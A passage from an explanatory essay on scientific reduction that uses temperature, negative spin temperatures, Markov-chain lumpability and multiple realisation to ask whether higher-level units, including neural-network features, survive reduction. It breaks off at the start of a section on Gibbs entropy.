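# What happens to higher-level objects under reduction, from temperature to the features of neural networks

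## Reduction and what makes a higher-level unit well defined

In the philosophy of science, a reduction accounts for one theory or description by a more detailed one. The standard example is heat. Thermodynamics describes a gas by its temperature, pressure and volume, while statistical mechanics describes it as an enormous number of moving molecules. In the nineteenth century, physicists derived the known gas laws, and a good deal more of thermodynamics, from assumptions about how the molecules move. Philosophers have discussed similar claims about chemistry and atomic physics, and about psychology and neuroscience. Each claim raises the question of what happens to the things in the less detailed description. If the molecules account for everything the gas does, its temperature may be as real as ever, real only under certain conditions, several quantities under one name, or a way of speaking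 that physics could drop.

The same question now arises for neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one use to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input, such as a sentence, so they differ from input to input. Together, the weights and activations determine the network's output. But people can learn very little from a list of several billion numbers, so researchers describe networks by their features. The word "feature" can mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text's being in French, or the part of the activations that represents that property.

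Gases and neural networks differ in what people knew before attempting a reduction. Nobody can read off the position of each molecule in a gas, but anyone with a copy of a network can print out every weight and activation. Thermodynamics was already a mature science with precise laws before anybody reduced it, while researchers studying networks have to look for the higher-level units and the laws about them at the same time.

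In physics, a microstate is a complete lower-level state of a system, such as the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas. A macrostate is a class of microstates that share the same higher-level values, such as all the arrangements of molecules that give a gas the same pressure and temperature. For a neural network, the microstate would be the weights plus the full set of activations on a given input, and a macrostate would group all the activations in which the same features are present. Grouping states this way is called coarse-graining. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, generalizes the idea by defining a level of description as a way of dividing a set of possibilities into classes. Its concepts can distinguish possibilities in different classes but not possibilities in the same class. One level is higher than another if its division is strictly coarser.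 Levels in this sense need not form a single ranking, since biology and geology can both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other.

Most ways of grouping a system's possible states are useless. For example, one could sort the microstates of a gas by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the container is odd or even. This property is definite, but physicists have no use for it.

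### Nagel's model and its correction

Most later accounts of reduction start from the one Ernest Nagel gave in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel took reduction to be a kind of explanation in which the laws of one science follow logically from the theory of another. Some reductions are easy. Reducing Galileo's laws of falling bodies to Newton's mechanics required no new vocabulary, because both are stated in terms of distances, times and speeds. Reduction is puzzling when the older science uses a word that the detailed theory lacks.

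Nagel's example is the gas law pV = kT, which relates pressure p and volume V to temperature T, with k a constant for a given mass of gas. The derivation starts from the assumption that the gas consists of a great many molecules, which are tiny, perfectly elastic spheres that obey Newton's laws and exert forces only when they collide with each other or with the walls. Since nobody can follow the molecules one by one, the derivation also needs the statistical assumption that, if the possible positions and velocities are divided into small cells, a molecule is equally likely to be in any of them, subject to some qualifications about the total energy. With pressure defined as the average momentum that the molecules transfer to the walls, it follows that pV = 2E/3, where E is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules taken together.

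This closely resembles the gas law, but it does not contain the term "temperature", and mechanics alone cannot introduce that term. The two equations match only if we also assume that 2E/3 = kT. Philosophers now call such an assumption a bridge law, because it links a term of the higher-level theory to terms of the lower-level one. Nagel accordingly set two formal conditions for a reduction, which he called connectability and derivability. Connectability requires bridge laws for any higher-level terms that the lower-level theory lacks. Derivability requires the higher-level laws to follow logically from the lower-level theory and the bridge laws together.

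Nagel thought that a bridge law such as 2E/3 = kT could be either a convention or a factual hypothesis, depending on how a physicist sets out the theory. It cannot simply report what the word "temperature" means, because people who say their milk is at 10 °C are not asserting anything about the energies of molecules. If the law is the only link between the molecules and anything measurable, no experiment can test it, and it is a convention. But a physicist can also tie other parts of the theory to measurements of viscosity or heat flow, calculate the kinetic energy from those, and compare the result with the thermometer reading. The law is then a factual hypothesis, because the comparison could show it to be false.

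Nagel argued that the derivation needs a bridge law even if physicists now define temperature as molecular energy, because the redefinition changes what the word means. The derived sentence would look like the gas law but mean something else, and physicists would still need to state how molecular energy is connected to what thermometers measure.

A reduction that fully met both conditions would leave the old units intact. Deduction preserves truth, so if the detailed theory, the bridge laws and the auxiliary assumptions are true, the old laws are true as well. But such reductions hardly ever occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* discusses the standard counterexample, which Nagel himself treated as an easy case of reduction. Galileo's law gives a falling body near the earth's surface a constant acceleration, whereas in Newton's theory the acceleration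 grows as the body nears the earth's centre. The change is only about three parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres, but the two theories still contradict each other, and a consistent theory cannot entail a law that contradicts it. Newton's theory entails only an approximation to Galileo's law.

Nagel accepted this in 1970 and answered that approximations can be included among the auxiliary assumptions. In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner had already proposed a model of reduction in which the detailed theory entails a corrected form of the old theory. The corrected form has to predict more accurately than the original in almost all cases and resemble it closely. It should also explain why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. Schaffner's main example came from optics. Starting from Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, Arnold Sommerfeld modified Fresnel's older laws for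 reflected and refracted polarised light, and the modified laws give predictions very close to Fresnel's.

The corrected model fits the history of physics much better, but it means that the truth of the new theory no longer guarantees the truth of the old one. Somebody has to judge whether the corrected version is close enough to the old theory for the old units to carry over. Strictly speaking, no falling stone has a constant acceleration. The derivation leaves open whether Galileo's quantity exists approximately, exists within limits, or never existed at all.

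### Replacement and abstraction

"Reduction" can mean either of two relations, and part of the answer depends on which is meant. Robertson and Wilson (2023), in *Theoretical Relicts*, call them horizontal and vertical reduction; this report calls them replacement and abstraction. In a replacement, a newer theory supersedes an older one about the same phenomena, as special relativity did classical mechanics. The two theories compete, and one is more accurate. Classical mechanics adds velocities, so half the speed of light plus half the speed of light makes the full speed of light. The relativistic rule gives four fifths of it. At the speeds of footballs and even rockets, the two rules give practically the same result.

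In an abstraction, a less detailed theory leaves out most of what the detailed one describes and is used to answer different questions. So it would be odd to ask whether the theory of fluids is less accurate than the mechanics of particles, or biology less accurate than chemistry. For example, we can work out how quickly a gas will settle down using an equation for the gas as a whole, which doesn't include the position of any particular molecule.

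Philosophers usually treat the units of a replaced theory as useful fictions at best, but accept the units of an abstract theory as real. Nobody thinks that a full account of viruses in terms of amino acids would show that there are no viruses. Robertson and Wilson argue that this contrast is too sharp, because a replaced theory can often be reinterpreted as an abstract one. First, we restrict the old theory to the range where it gets the dependencies right, such as speeds much lower than that of light. The boundary of this range is vague, but it is generally clear whether a particular application falls within it. Second, we read the theory as a coarser description that draws fewer distinctions and answers its questions less precisely, rather than as a fine-grained description that is slightly wrong. It can then be completely true within its range. On this view, space and time, as separate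 things, are real features of the world of slow-moving bodies, even though relativity merges them into spacetime.

One worry is that this procedure could rescue any theory. Thales's claim that everything is water is true if restricted to ice cubes, and chemists could save phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly give off, by identifying it with an absence of oxygen. Robertson and Wilson concede that the conversion is always possible, but add a condition on when to carry it out: the restricted theory must explain some phenomenon of independent interest better than the detailed theory does. Newton's mechanics meets this condition because it explains why a ball missed the goal better than relativity does. Phlogiston theory fails because oxygen chemistry explains combustion at least as well in every case. Robertson and Wilson require an objective standard for "better" and mention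 several candidates, but deliberately do not choose among them, so two people who accept their condition could still disagree about a hard case.

Another objection, which Juha Saatsi has pressed, is that the old and new theories contradict each other even where their predictions agree. For example, Newton's theory and general relativity give incompatible accounts of what gravitational force is. Robertson and Wilson answer that the restriction removes exactly the parts of the old theory that conflict with the new one. This seems right, but it means that a unit can lose some of the properties people once thought essential to it when it is reduced.

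Descriptions of a neural network by its features are attempts at abstraction. They do not replace an older theory or compete with the arithmetic of weights and activations, so showing that a feature consists of activations gives no reason to doubt that it exists. Like other higher-level descriptions, they may hold only in a limited domain. A feature might behave as described on ordinary prose but not on computer code.

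### From retention to elimination

Schaffner's idea that reductions correct the old theory by larger or smaller amounts suggested to some philosophers that the survival of its units is also a matter of degree. Clifford Hooker developed this view in 1981, and Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland and John Bickle developed similar ones, known together as the "New Wave". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains, they construct an image of the old theory in the vocabulary of the detailed theory, then compare the image with the original. If the match is close and needs few false assumptions, the reduction is "smooth", and scientists may identify the old units with the new ones. If the resemblance is faint and the assumptions are far from true, the reduction is "bumpy", and scientists discard the old units, as they did phlogiston. The Churchlands argued that beliefs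 and desires, the units of everyday psychology, might also be discarded once neuroscience had matured.

Ronald Endicott has objected that the New Wave offers either too little or nothing new. He argues that at the bumpy end one theory replaces another without any reduction, while at the smooth end the scheme repeats Nagel's in different terms. This is a fair objection to the New Wave as a theory of reduction, but its range of outcomes is still useful, whether or not we call replacement a kind of reduction.

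A single scale from smooth to bumpy reductions leaves out regrouping, however, in which units merge or split. Nagel noted that a reducing science may treat traits that seemed plainly different as identical, which merges two units into one. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim suggested that "pain" might split, having no single counterpart in the nervous system although human pain, lizard pain and octopus pain each have one. Regrouping can leave the system with better units than it had before, so it is neither a mild case of elimination nor a poor case of retention. A unit may therefore be kept, kept within limits (as space and time are at low speeds), regrouped or dropped.

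### Four tests for a unit

How well two theories match is a question about whole theories, but some units of a theory can survive reduction better than others. Four tests help to judge the units one at a time. This report uses them to organize a scattered literature, and none of the authors above proposed them as a set.

1. Determinacy: does the lower-level state fix whether the unit is present and what value it has?
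2. Closure: do the higher-level units suffice to predict their own later values, without further lower-level detail?
3. Uniqueness: do independent procedures arrive at the same units, apart from relabelling?
4. Unity: do the instances of a unit have enough in common to support the same generalisations?

Determinacy is the easiest condition to satisfy. Defining a macrostate as a class of microstates satisfies it automatically, so even the odd-or-even property of the gas qualifies. It fails when nobody has specified exactly which microstates belong to the class, or when the value depends on something outside the system, such as the describer's purposes.

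The odd-or-even property fails closure because it flips each time a molecule crosses the middle of the container, and only the microstate determines when the next crossing happens. Robertson and Wilson describe closure as a "meshing" of the two levels, meaning that the details a coarse-graining omits must make no difference to how the coarse-grained quantities change over time. They add that many choices of coarse-graining are bad and that good ones are hard to find.

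A system with three states, a, b and c, makes the requirement exact. At each time step, the probabilities for its next state depend only on its current state, which makes it a Markov chain. From a or b, the system moves to c with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. From c, it moves to a or b with equal probability. An observer who cannot tell a from b, and so treats them as one group G, can still predict G as well as someone who can tell them apart. Whichever of the two states the system is in, it moves to c with probability 0.3 and remains in G with probability 0.7, so the group has its own transition law.

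Change one number, and let b move to c with probability 0.5. If q is the probability that the hidden state is a, the chance of leaving G at the next tick is

0.3q + 0.5(1 − q),

and q depends on what has happened so far. When the system has just come from c, a and b are equally likely and the chance of leaving is 0.40. If it stays in G for one tick, a becomes the better bet, since b loses its occupants faster, and the chance falls to about 0.38. After another tick it is about 0.37, and over a long stay it approaches 0.3. There is no single number to write down for the passage from G to c. The observer can improve the forecast by remembering how long the system has been in G, which is an indirect way of guessing at the hidden state.

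The general condition, called lumpability, comes from Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1976). According to the theorem, as restated in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016), a chain is lumpable under a given grouping if and only if, for every pair of groups, the probability of moving into the second group is the same from every state in the first. Most groupings fail this condition, and *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property, which means that the present state no longer contains everything relevant to the next one. The same chain can be lumpable under one grouping and not under another, so closure depends on the choice of units as well as on the system. In the first version above, pairing a with b works, but pairing a with c does not, because the system can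 go from c to b but never directly from a to b.

*State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* distinguishes strong from weak lumpability. Lumpability is strong if the grouped process has its own law whatever the starting distribution over the states, and weak if it has one for at least some starting distribution. Suppose that b still has a 0.5 chance of leaving G, but that c now leads back only to a. A system that starts in a will never visit b, so G obeys a law with a 0.3 chance of leaving. If the system starts in b, that law fails. This is a small, precise model of a higher-level unit that holds only under certain conditions.

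Rosas and colleagues, in *Software in the natural world* (2024), base a general account of higher levels on the strong version. They group a process's histories by the predictions they lead to and call the groups causal states. They prove that the process has closed higher levels, meaning that prediction at those levels needs no lower-level information, if and only if its causal states are strongly lumpable. Few units in nature will meet this condition exactly. If b leaked at 0.31 instead of 0.5, the grouping would fail the condition, but a forecaster who used 0.3 throughout would never be wrong by more than 0.01. In practice, it is more useful to ask how large the error is and how fast it grows.

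Closure also doesn't pick out a single set of units. Putting all the states into one group always satisfies the condition, as does leaving every state ungrouped, and there may be several closed groupings in between. This is why uniqueness needs a separate test. The rationale for that test comes from Wimsatt's *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), which proposed "robustness" as a criterion for what is real. A thing is robust if people can detect, measure, derive or produce it in a variety of independent ways. Methods with independent errors are unlikely to all go wrong together. If three such methods each go wrong one time in five, all three go wrong together less than one time in a hundred. Nagel's check on temperature through viscosity and heat flow has the same structure.

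The independence is essential, but it is hard to establish and easy to assume mistakenly. Wimsatt points out that test designers chose questions for newer IQ tests partly for their agreement with older tests, so the agreement between tests is weak evidence that they measure something real. His most instructive case is the mesosome, a supposed organelle that biologists saw in electron micrographs of bacteria. It appeared under several treatments, but its size and number varied with how the sample was prepared, which should not happen with a real organelle. By the mid-1980s biologists had recipes for producing or avoiding mesosomes, and strong evidence that they were infoldings of the cell membrane caused by the preparation itself.

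Uniqueness is a slightly stronger requirement than robustness. Two methods may each find something real and still divide the system differently, just as two maps of the same country may divide it by language or by river basin. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one answer, apart from the names of the parts. Disagreement between methods does not by itself show whether the methods are bad or the system has more than one good division into units.

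Unity is about how instances compare, often across different systems, whereas closure is about how one system changes over time. One can form the unit "being in one of these states" from any collection of lower-level states. Some philosophers have been willing to identify pain with a long disjunction of this kind, covering every sort of nervous system in which pain occurs. The disjunction satisfies determinacy by construction. Whether it counts as one unit depends on whether what researchers learn about pain in humans also holds of octopuses. If it does, the variety of realisers (the lower-level states that play the role of pain in each species) does not prevent pain from being one unit, and philosophers speak of multiple realisation. If each species needs its own laws, Lewis and Kim's advice to split the unit looks better.

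## Temperature

Long before anyone explained temperature by molecules, chemists had to distinguish it from heat. For much of the eighteenth century, people used "heat" for both what a thermometer shows and what a fire puts into a pan of water. Around 1760 Joseph Black, a chemist in Glasgow, showed that these are different. He hung two similar flasks in a large hall, one containing ice and the other the same amount of water just above freezing. The water warmed by 7 °F in half an hour. The ice took 21 times as long to melt and reach the same temperature. If both flasks took in heat at the same rate, the ice had absorbed enough to warm that much water by 147 °F, yet its temperature had risen by only 8 °F. The rest of the heat, enough to warm the water by 139 °F, had melted the ice without warming it. The modern figure is about 143 °F.

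Black's result separated the quantity of heat from temperature, but left open what heat was. In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier included "caloric" in his list of chemical elements. He and his followers took it to be a weightless fluid that flows from warm bodies to cold ones and cannot be created or destroyed. Pierre-Simon Laplace used this idea to explain why Newton's calculated speed of sound was about 15 per cent too low. He argued that rapid compression squeezes caloric out of the air and warms it. In 1824 Sadi Carnot compared caloric flowing from hot to cold in a steam engine to water falling through a water wheel, and concluded that the best possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works.

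But friction produces heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing. Count Rumford observed this in 1798 while boring cannon, and in the 1840s James Joule found that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat. If heat can be produced without limit, it isn't a conserved substance, so by the 1850s physicists were abandoning caloric. They kept Laplace's correction and Carnot's conclusion, with new justifications, and when no work is being done they still balance gains and losses of heat as Black did. This fits Robertson and Wilson's condition for keeping part of an old theory. In Black's flasks, treating heat as conserved explains what happens well enough, and calling it a fluid adds nothing to the explanation.

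### Mean kinetic energy and where it fails

Temperature itself came through the loss of caloric unharmed, and the theory of gases then gave it a realiser. For a dilute gas of single atoms, Nagel's bridge law becomes

mean kinetic energy per atom = (3/2)kT,

where T is the temperature above absolute zero in kelvins and k is now Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (Nagel's k was a constant for a whole mass of gas). At 300 K, a warm room, each atom has on average about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Helium atoms with that energy move at roughly 1,370 metres per second. Xenon atoms are some 33 times heavier and move at only about 240, so two gases at the same temperature agree in the energy of their atoms but not in their speed.

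The average energy in this law excludes motion of the gas as a whole, since a bottle of helium on a moving train is no hotter than one on the platform. The average must also cover a great many atoms. In a sample of 100 atoms in contact with a large body at 300 K, the mean energy typically differs from its expected value by about 8 per cent, while for a gram of helium the fluctuation is far too small to measure.

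The proportion between energy and temperature fails for cold solids. The energy of a vibrating atom in a crystal comes in steps, and the proportion breaks down when kT is small compared with a step. Because of quantum mechanics, the atoms also keep moving at absolute zero. In diamond, whose atoms are light and stiffly bound, this motion is so large that applying the gas formula near absolute zero would give a temperature of roughly 800 K.

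Other systems have a temperature without any moving atoms. Physicists measure the temperature of the radiation inside a hot oven from its spectrum. The faint microwave radiation that fills space also has a temperature, about 2.7 K. The nuclei in many crystals behave as tiny magnets, called spins. Their energy in a magnetic field depends on which way they point, so they can be hot or cold without moving from place to place.

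### The general definition

What these systems share is a relation between energy and the number of ways of arranging it. Let W be the number of microstates a system has at energy E, and let its entropy S be k ln W (which microstates to count is a further question). Then

1/T = dS/dE,

with the volume and any external fields held constant. In words, 1/T is the rate at which entropy rises as the system gains energy.

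This quantity can be called temperature because it determines which way energy flows between two bodies in contact. If a small transfer of energy raises the receiver's entropy by more than it lowers the giver's, the pair has more microstates available afterward, so energy is overwhelmingly likely to flow that way. The flow stops when dS/dE is equal in both bodies. For a dilute gas of N atoms, W grows roughly as E to the power 3N/2, which makes 1/T equal to 3Nk/2E. Rearranging this gives the bridge law again, so the general definition amounts to mean kinetic energy in a gas.

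Spins give a different answer. Take N of them, each with a lower and an upper energy level separated by a gap e, and suppose that n are in the upper level, or "excited". The energy is ne, and the number of microstates is the number of ways of choosing which n spins are excited, N!/(n!(N − n)!). For large numbers, the slope works out as

1/T = (k/e) ln((N − n)/n).

When a quarter of the spins are excited, the logarithm is ln 3 and kT is about 0.91e. When half are excited, the logarithm is zero, so the temperature is infinite. When three quarters are excited, kT is about −0.91e.

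Four spins are enough to show how an absolute temperature can be negative. With zero, one, two, three or four spins excited, the number of possible arrangements is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Past the halfway point, adding energy reduces the number of arrangements, so entropy falls as energy rises. Temperature is the inverse of the slope of entropy against energy, so it is negative in this range. A gas doesn't reach negative temperatures because its atoms can always move faster, whereas a set of spins has a maximum energy.

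Negative temperatures are hotter than positive ones. A set of spins with three quarters excited has a negative temperature because it gains entropy when it loses energy. An ordinary body gains entropy when it receives energy, so energy flows from the spins to the body whatever the body's temperature. From coldest to hottest, the scale runs from just above zero up to plus infinity, then from minus infinity up to just below zero. This order looks odd only because physicists chose T as the variable instead of 1/T, which passes smoothly through zero when half the spins are excited.

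### Negative temperatures in the laboratory

Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced such a state in 1951, as reported in *A Nuclear Spin System at Negative Temperature*. They used a crystal of lithium fluoride, in which the nuclear spins exchange energy with one another in about a hundred-thousandth of a second but take around five minutes to come into balance with the crystal's vibrating atoms. They let the spins settle in a strong magnetic field, moved the crystal into a weak one, and reversed the weak field so quickly that the spins could not turn with it. Most of the spins that had been in the lower level were now in the upper one. When they returned the crystal to the strong field, it gave out energy at the frequency where it normally absorbs it. Over the next few minutes this inverted signal shrank to nothing, and the ordinary signal grew in its place.

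In 2013 a Munich group led by Ulrich Schneider and Immanuel Bloch reported a negative temperature for the motion of potassium atoms. The atoms were in a lattice of laser light that put an upper limit on their kinetic energy. Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert objected to the idea of negative temperature in *Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures* (2014). They disputed which entropy to use in 1/T = dS/dE, not what the experiments had measured. They used a definition due to Gibbs, which counts all the microstates with energy up to E instead of those at E. That total can only grow as E grows, so the temperature can never be negative.

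The reason given for using the Gibbs count was its consistency with mechanics. An entropy also determines a pressure, and the Gibbs count gives exactly the average mechanical pressure, even for a system of a few particles, while the usual count gives it only approximately. Likewise, the Gibbs count gives the energy of a gas as exactly E = (3N/2)kT, while the usual count gives (3N/2 − 1)kT. The difference is negligible for a jar of helium, but not for a single atom.

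Daan Frenkel and Patrick Warren replied in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures* (2015) that the Gibbs temperature fails a more basic requirement, that bodies in thermal equilibrium with each other have the same temperature. If three quarters of the spins described above are excited, the Gibbs formula gives kT of about 10⁵⁸e for a set of 1,000 spins and about 10¹¹⁵e for a set of 2,000. Yet on average no energy passes between the two sets when they touch. Hilbert, Peter Hänggi and Dunkel countered that for a broad class of isolated systems only the Gibbs entropy satisfies exact versions of the zeroth, first and second laws of thermodynamics.

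Opinion has since mostly settled in favour of negative temperatures. A long review by Marco Baldovin and colleagues, *Statistical mechanics of systems with negative temperature* (2021), defends them, and experimenters have gone on to use them, for instance with light in coupled loops of optical fibre. Frenkel and Warren's objection seems decisive for large systems, because a quantity that can't be used to predict which way heat will flow doesn't serve the main purpose of a temperature. The objection is weaker for very small isolated systems, since no definition keeps every property that temperature has in a large one.

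### Systems with no single temperature

Suppose two streams of helium atoms, each moving at 1,370 metres per second, meet head on. Their mean kinetic energy is the same as in a gas at 300 K, but all of the motion is along one line. The temperature calculated from motion along that line would be 900 K, while the temperature calculated from motion across it would be zero. The microstate determines the mean kinetic energy but not a temperature, because the formula relating them applies only at equilibrium. At ordinary pressure, collisions randomise the directions within about a nanosecond, and the gas is then at 300 K.

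This speed is why temperature is so useful away from perfect equilibrium. In a metal rod with one end in a flame, each small region reaches local equilibrium much faster than heat travels along the rod, so each region has its own temperature. Given the properties of the metal and what happens at its ends, Fourier's heat equation predicts later temperatures from present ones. Temperature passes the closure test here because the prediction doesn't require following the atoms.

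A single temperature fails that test in Purcell and Pound's crystal. Two crystals can have lattices at 300 K but spins in quite different states, and they will behave differently over the next few minutes. Giving the spins and the lattice separate temperatures restores closure. The gap between the two values of 1/T shrinks exponentially, with a time constant of about five minutes, so spins that begin at −300 K in a 300 K lattice should pass through infinite temperature after about three and a half minutes. In 1958, Anatole Abragam and Warren Proctor tested spin temperature more strictly. They prepared the lithium and fluorine nuclei of such a crystal at different temperatures and let them exchange energy. The spins reached a common temperature close to the one a calculation like Black's predicts. So a crystal can have two well-defined temperatures for a while before they merge into the ordinary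 single one.

### Many realisers

So temperature has at least three different realisers: the motion of atoms, the energy of radiation and the orientation of spins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports that Clifford Hooker, Patricia Churchland and others used such historical cases to argue that multiple realisation need not prevent a reduction. Its list contrasts gases with solids, plasmas and empty space, but gases, solids and plasmas are more alike than this suggests. In classical physics, the atoms of a solid and the ions and electrons of a plasma in equilibrium have a mean kinetic energy of (3/2)kT, just as gas atoms do, whatever forces act between them, so the harder cases are radiation and spins.

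*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) gives the classic argument that multiple realisation does prevent reduction. Fodor took reduction to require a bridge law matching each kind in the higher-level science with a kind in physics, where a kind is, roughly, whatever a science's laws mention. Most properties, like the odd-or-even property of a gas, are not kinds. His main example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. People have paid with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description of every payment would be an enormous list of alternatives joined by "or", including possible forms of money as well as actual ones. No law of physics is about the things on that list as a group, so they do not form a kind in physics.

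Fodor accepted that every individual payment is a physical event. He claimed that economics and psychology group physical events in ways that are not useful in physics, and that these groupings are legitimate because they support true generalisations.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that the realisers are varied but drew the opposite conclusion. His example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. If we learned that all of the millions of jade samples examined so far were jadeite, we would no longer think the generalisation that jade is green was well supported, because nobody would have looked at any nephrite. A genuine law is projectible, meaning that its observed instances support unobserved ones. If generalisations about arbitrary either-or groupings were projectible, evidence would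 be far too easy to obtain. Observations of green emeralds would support "everything that is an emerald or a raven is green", and so would support the claim that ravens are green.

Emeralds can also be described as "African or non-African", but that doesn't make them two kinds. Kim replied that the problem is the difference between the realisers, not the word "or". He argued that if pain's realisers in humans and Martians differ as much as Fodor's argument requires, a law about human pain gives no reason to expect the same of Martians. Defining pain as the property of having some state that plays the pain role doesn't help, because having one of several states is just having the first, or the second, or the third. Kim's argument relies on the principle that each instance of a higher-level property has exactly the causal powers of its realiser, since extra powers would have to appear from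 nowhere. He would therefore split such a kind and give each realiser its own local reduction, leaving only a shared concept.

Temperature is a good test of this, because its history includes a projection from one realiser to a very different one. In 1884 Ludwig Boltzmann applied the laws of heat engines, whose evidence came from steam and gases, to radiation. If the energy density u of radiation in a closed oven depends only on temperature, those laws require that

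u = T(dp/dT) − p,

where p is the pressure. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism gives the pressure of radiation as u/3. Substituting this gives T(du/dT) = 4u, so u is proportional to the fourth power of T, and doubling the temperature multiplies the energy by 16. Josef Stefan had inferred the same fourth-power rule from measurements five years earlier. Jade offers nothing comparable. Observations of jadeite are no help in predicting nephrite, but experiments on steam did help to predict the behaviour of light.

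Some of what physicists learn about temperature in one kind of system doesn't carry over to others, and for those findings Kim's account is right. The energy needed to warm a gas of single atoms by one degree is constant over a wide range of temperatures. For a cold insulating crystal it is proportional to the cube of the temperature, and for two-level spins it rises to a peak and then declines as the temperature increases. These are local laws, each with its own derivation, and for them temperature is several kinds. It is a single kind for the laws about equilibrium, the direction of heat flow and the maximum efficiency of an engine, which hold for every realiser because they depend only on how entropy varies with energy.

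Kim could answer that this makes temperature a poor example of multiple realisation, because if all its realisers share a value of dS/dE, they aren't so disparate. Lyre (2009) argues in this way about a whole class of cases in *The “Multirealization” of Multiple Realizability*. Pendulums, springs and electrical circuits can all be harmonic oscillators, and they share a relation rather than a material, namely a restoring force proportional to the displacement. Lyre also counts water as multiply realised, because hydrogen has three isotopes, but considers this harmless because the laws of water mostly concern what the isotopes share. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists water as probably not multiply realised. The two sources agree on the chemistry but disagree about which differences count.

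If Lyre is right, temperature does reduce, but to something less tangible than molecular motion. The slope dS/dE depends on how many microstates the system would have with slightly more energy. We couldn't work this out from the atoms' present positions and speeds without the laws that govern them. The same reasoning weakens Fodor's case as a general argument. He listed the molecular theory of heat among the successes of reduction, yet temperature is multiply realised by his own standard, so we can't conclude that a unit is irreducible just because its realisers vary. Money might still be irreducible, if payments have nothing in common that physics could describe.

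### Defining temperature by its role

Functional reduction turns this lesson into a method: specify a higher-level unit by what it does, then look in the lower-level theory for whatever does it. Lorenzetti's *Two Forms of Functional Reductionism in Physics* (2024) introduces the idea with temperature: if thermodynamics defines temperature by its role, and mean kinetic energy plays that role, then temperature reduces to mean kinetic energy. As the failures above show, mean kinetic energy plays that role only in some systems. In a gas, the quantity that plays it is two thirds of the mean kinetic energy divided by k. In a set of two-level spins, it is e divided by k ln((N − n)/n), and in radiation it is proportional to the fourth root of the energy density.

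One attraction of the version David Lewis developed is that the bridge laws are no longer extra assumptions. They follow from the role and the lower-level theory together, much as (3/2)kT followed from counting the microstates of a gas. Lorenzetti notes that this version, which states roles in formal logic, has trouble with realisers that fit only approximately. This is a real problem for temperature, because the usual formula for a gas of N atoms contains a stray −1.

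Philosophers also disagree about what the higher-level word then refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between views on whether it names whatever plays the role in a given system or the property of having something that plays the role. The choice matters for temperature because we constantly compare temperatures across realisers, whereas for pain it can seem merely verbal. If "temperature" named kinetic energy in a gas and a proportion of excited spins in a crystal, it would be hard to say what the gas and the spins have in common when both are at 300 K. On the second view, they have in common that no net energy would flow between them. This view also addresses Kim's complaint that the role property is only a list joined by "or", since equilibrium determines which energy of the gas goes with which proportion of excited spins.

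The method depends on the role being clear, but temperature's role has several parts, and one quantity may not fill them all. Dunkel and Hilbert gave priority to exact agreement with mechanics, Frenkel and Warren to equality in equilibrium, and for an inverted set of spins no quantity satisfies both. Chua (2023), in *T Falls Apart*, finds a similar problem in special relativity. Four ways of establishing temperature agree in classical physics (Carnot's ideal engine, an ordinary thermometer, the kinetic theory of gases and the spectrum of radiation), but their relativistic counterparts disagree about the temperature of a moving body. Physicists have variously argued that a fast-moving body is colder than it is at rest, hotter, or the same temperature. Chua suggests that we might either drop temperature in this setting, as physicists dropped absolute simultaneity, or accept several relativistic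 notions of it, as with rotation. Neither option changes the temperature of a body at rest relative to the thermometer, where all four procedures still agree.

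## Entropy and the second law

Temperature is one quantity that can be realised in many ways. Entropy poses a different problem because statistical mechanics has several quantities by that name, and they behave differently when a gas is out of equilibrium.

Rudolf Clausius introduced the word in 1865 for something physicists could work out from heat and temperature alone. When a body takes in a small amount of heat dQ at absolute temperature T, slowly enough that the process could equally well run backwards, its entropy changes by

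dS = dQ/T.

Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334,000 joules of heat at 273 K, so it raises the entropy of the water by about 1,220 joules per kelvin (J/K). If 100 joules of heat flow from a body at 400 K to one at 300 K, the first loses 0.25 J/K and the second gains 0.33 J/K, so the total rises. The reverse flow would lower the total and violate Clausius's second law, which states that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

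Suppose that a gas fills the left half of an insulated box, with a vacuum on the right, and someone removes the partition. The gas spreads through the whole box, and its entropy increases even though no heat has entered. Clausius's formula applies only to slow, reversible processes, so to calculate the increase in this sudden expansion, we need a reversible process with the same beginning and end. For example, the gas could push a piston slowly outward while a heat bath keeps the gas at a constant temperature. At 300 K, a mole of gas absorbs about 1,730 joules while doubling its volume this way, and dividing by 300 gives 5.8 J/K. The entropy of a gas in equilibrium doesn't depend on how it got there, so the sudden expansion increases the entropy by the same amount. Clausius's definition doesn't give the gas an entropy while it is still rushing into the empty half.

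### Boltzmann's entropy and Gibbs's

Boltzmann's entropy is the k ln W from the definition of temperature, with W now counting the microstates in the system's current macrostate. Removing the partition doubles the number of positions available to each molecule, so for N molecules W grows by a factor of 2^N and the entropy rises by Nk ln 2. For a mole, this is again 5.8 J/K.

The same count gives the chance of later finding all the molecules back in the left half. For ten molecules it is 1 in 1,024, and for a hundred it is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For a mole, the chance written as a decimal would begin with about 1.8 × 10²³ zeros.

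J. Willard Gibbs started instead from a probability distribution over microstates. If p is the probability of each microstate, his entropy is

S = −k Σ p ln p,

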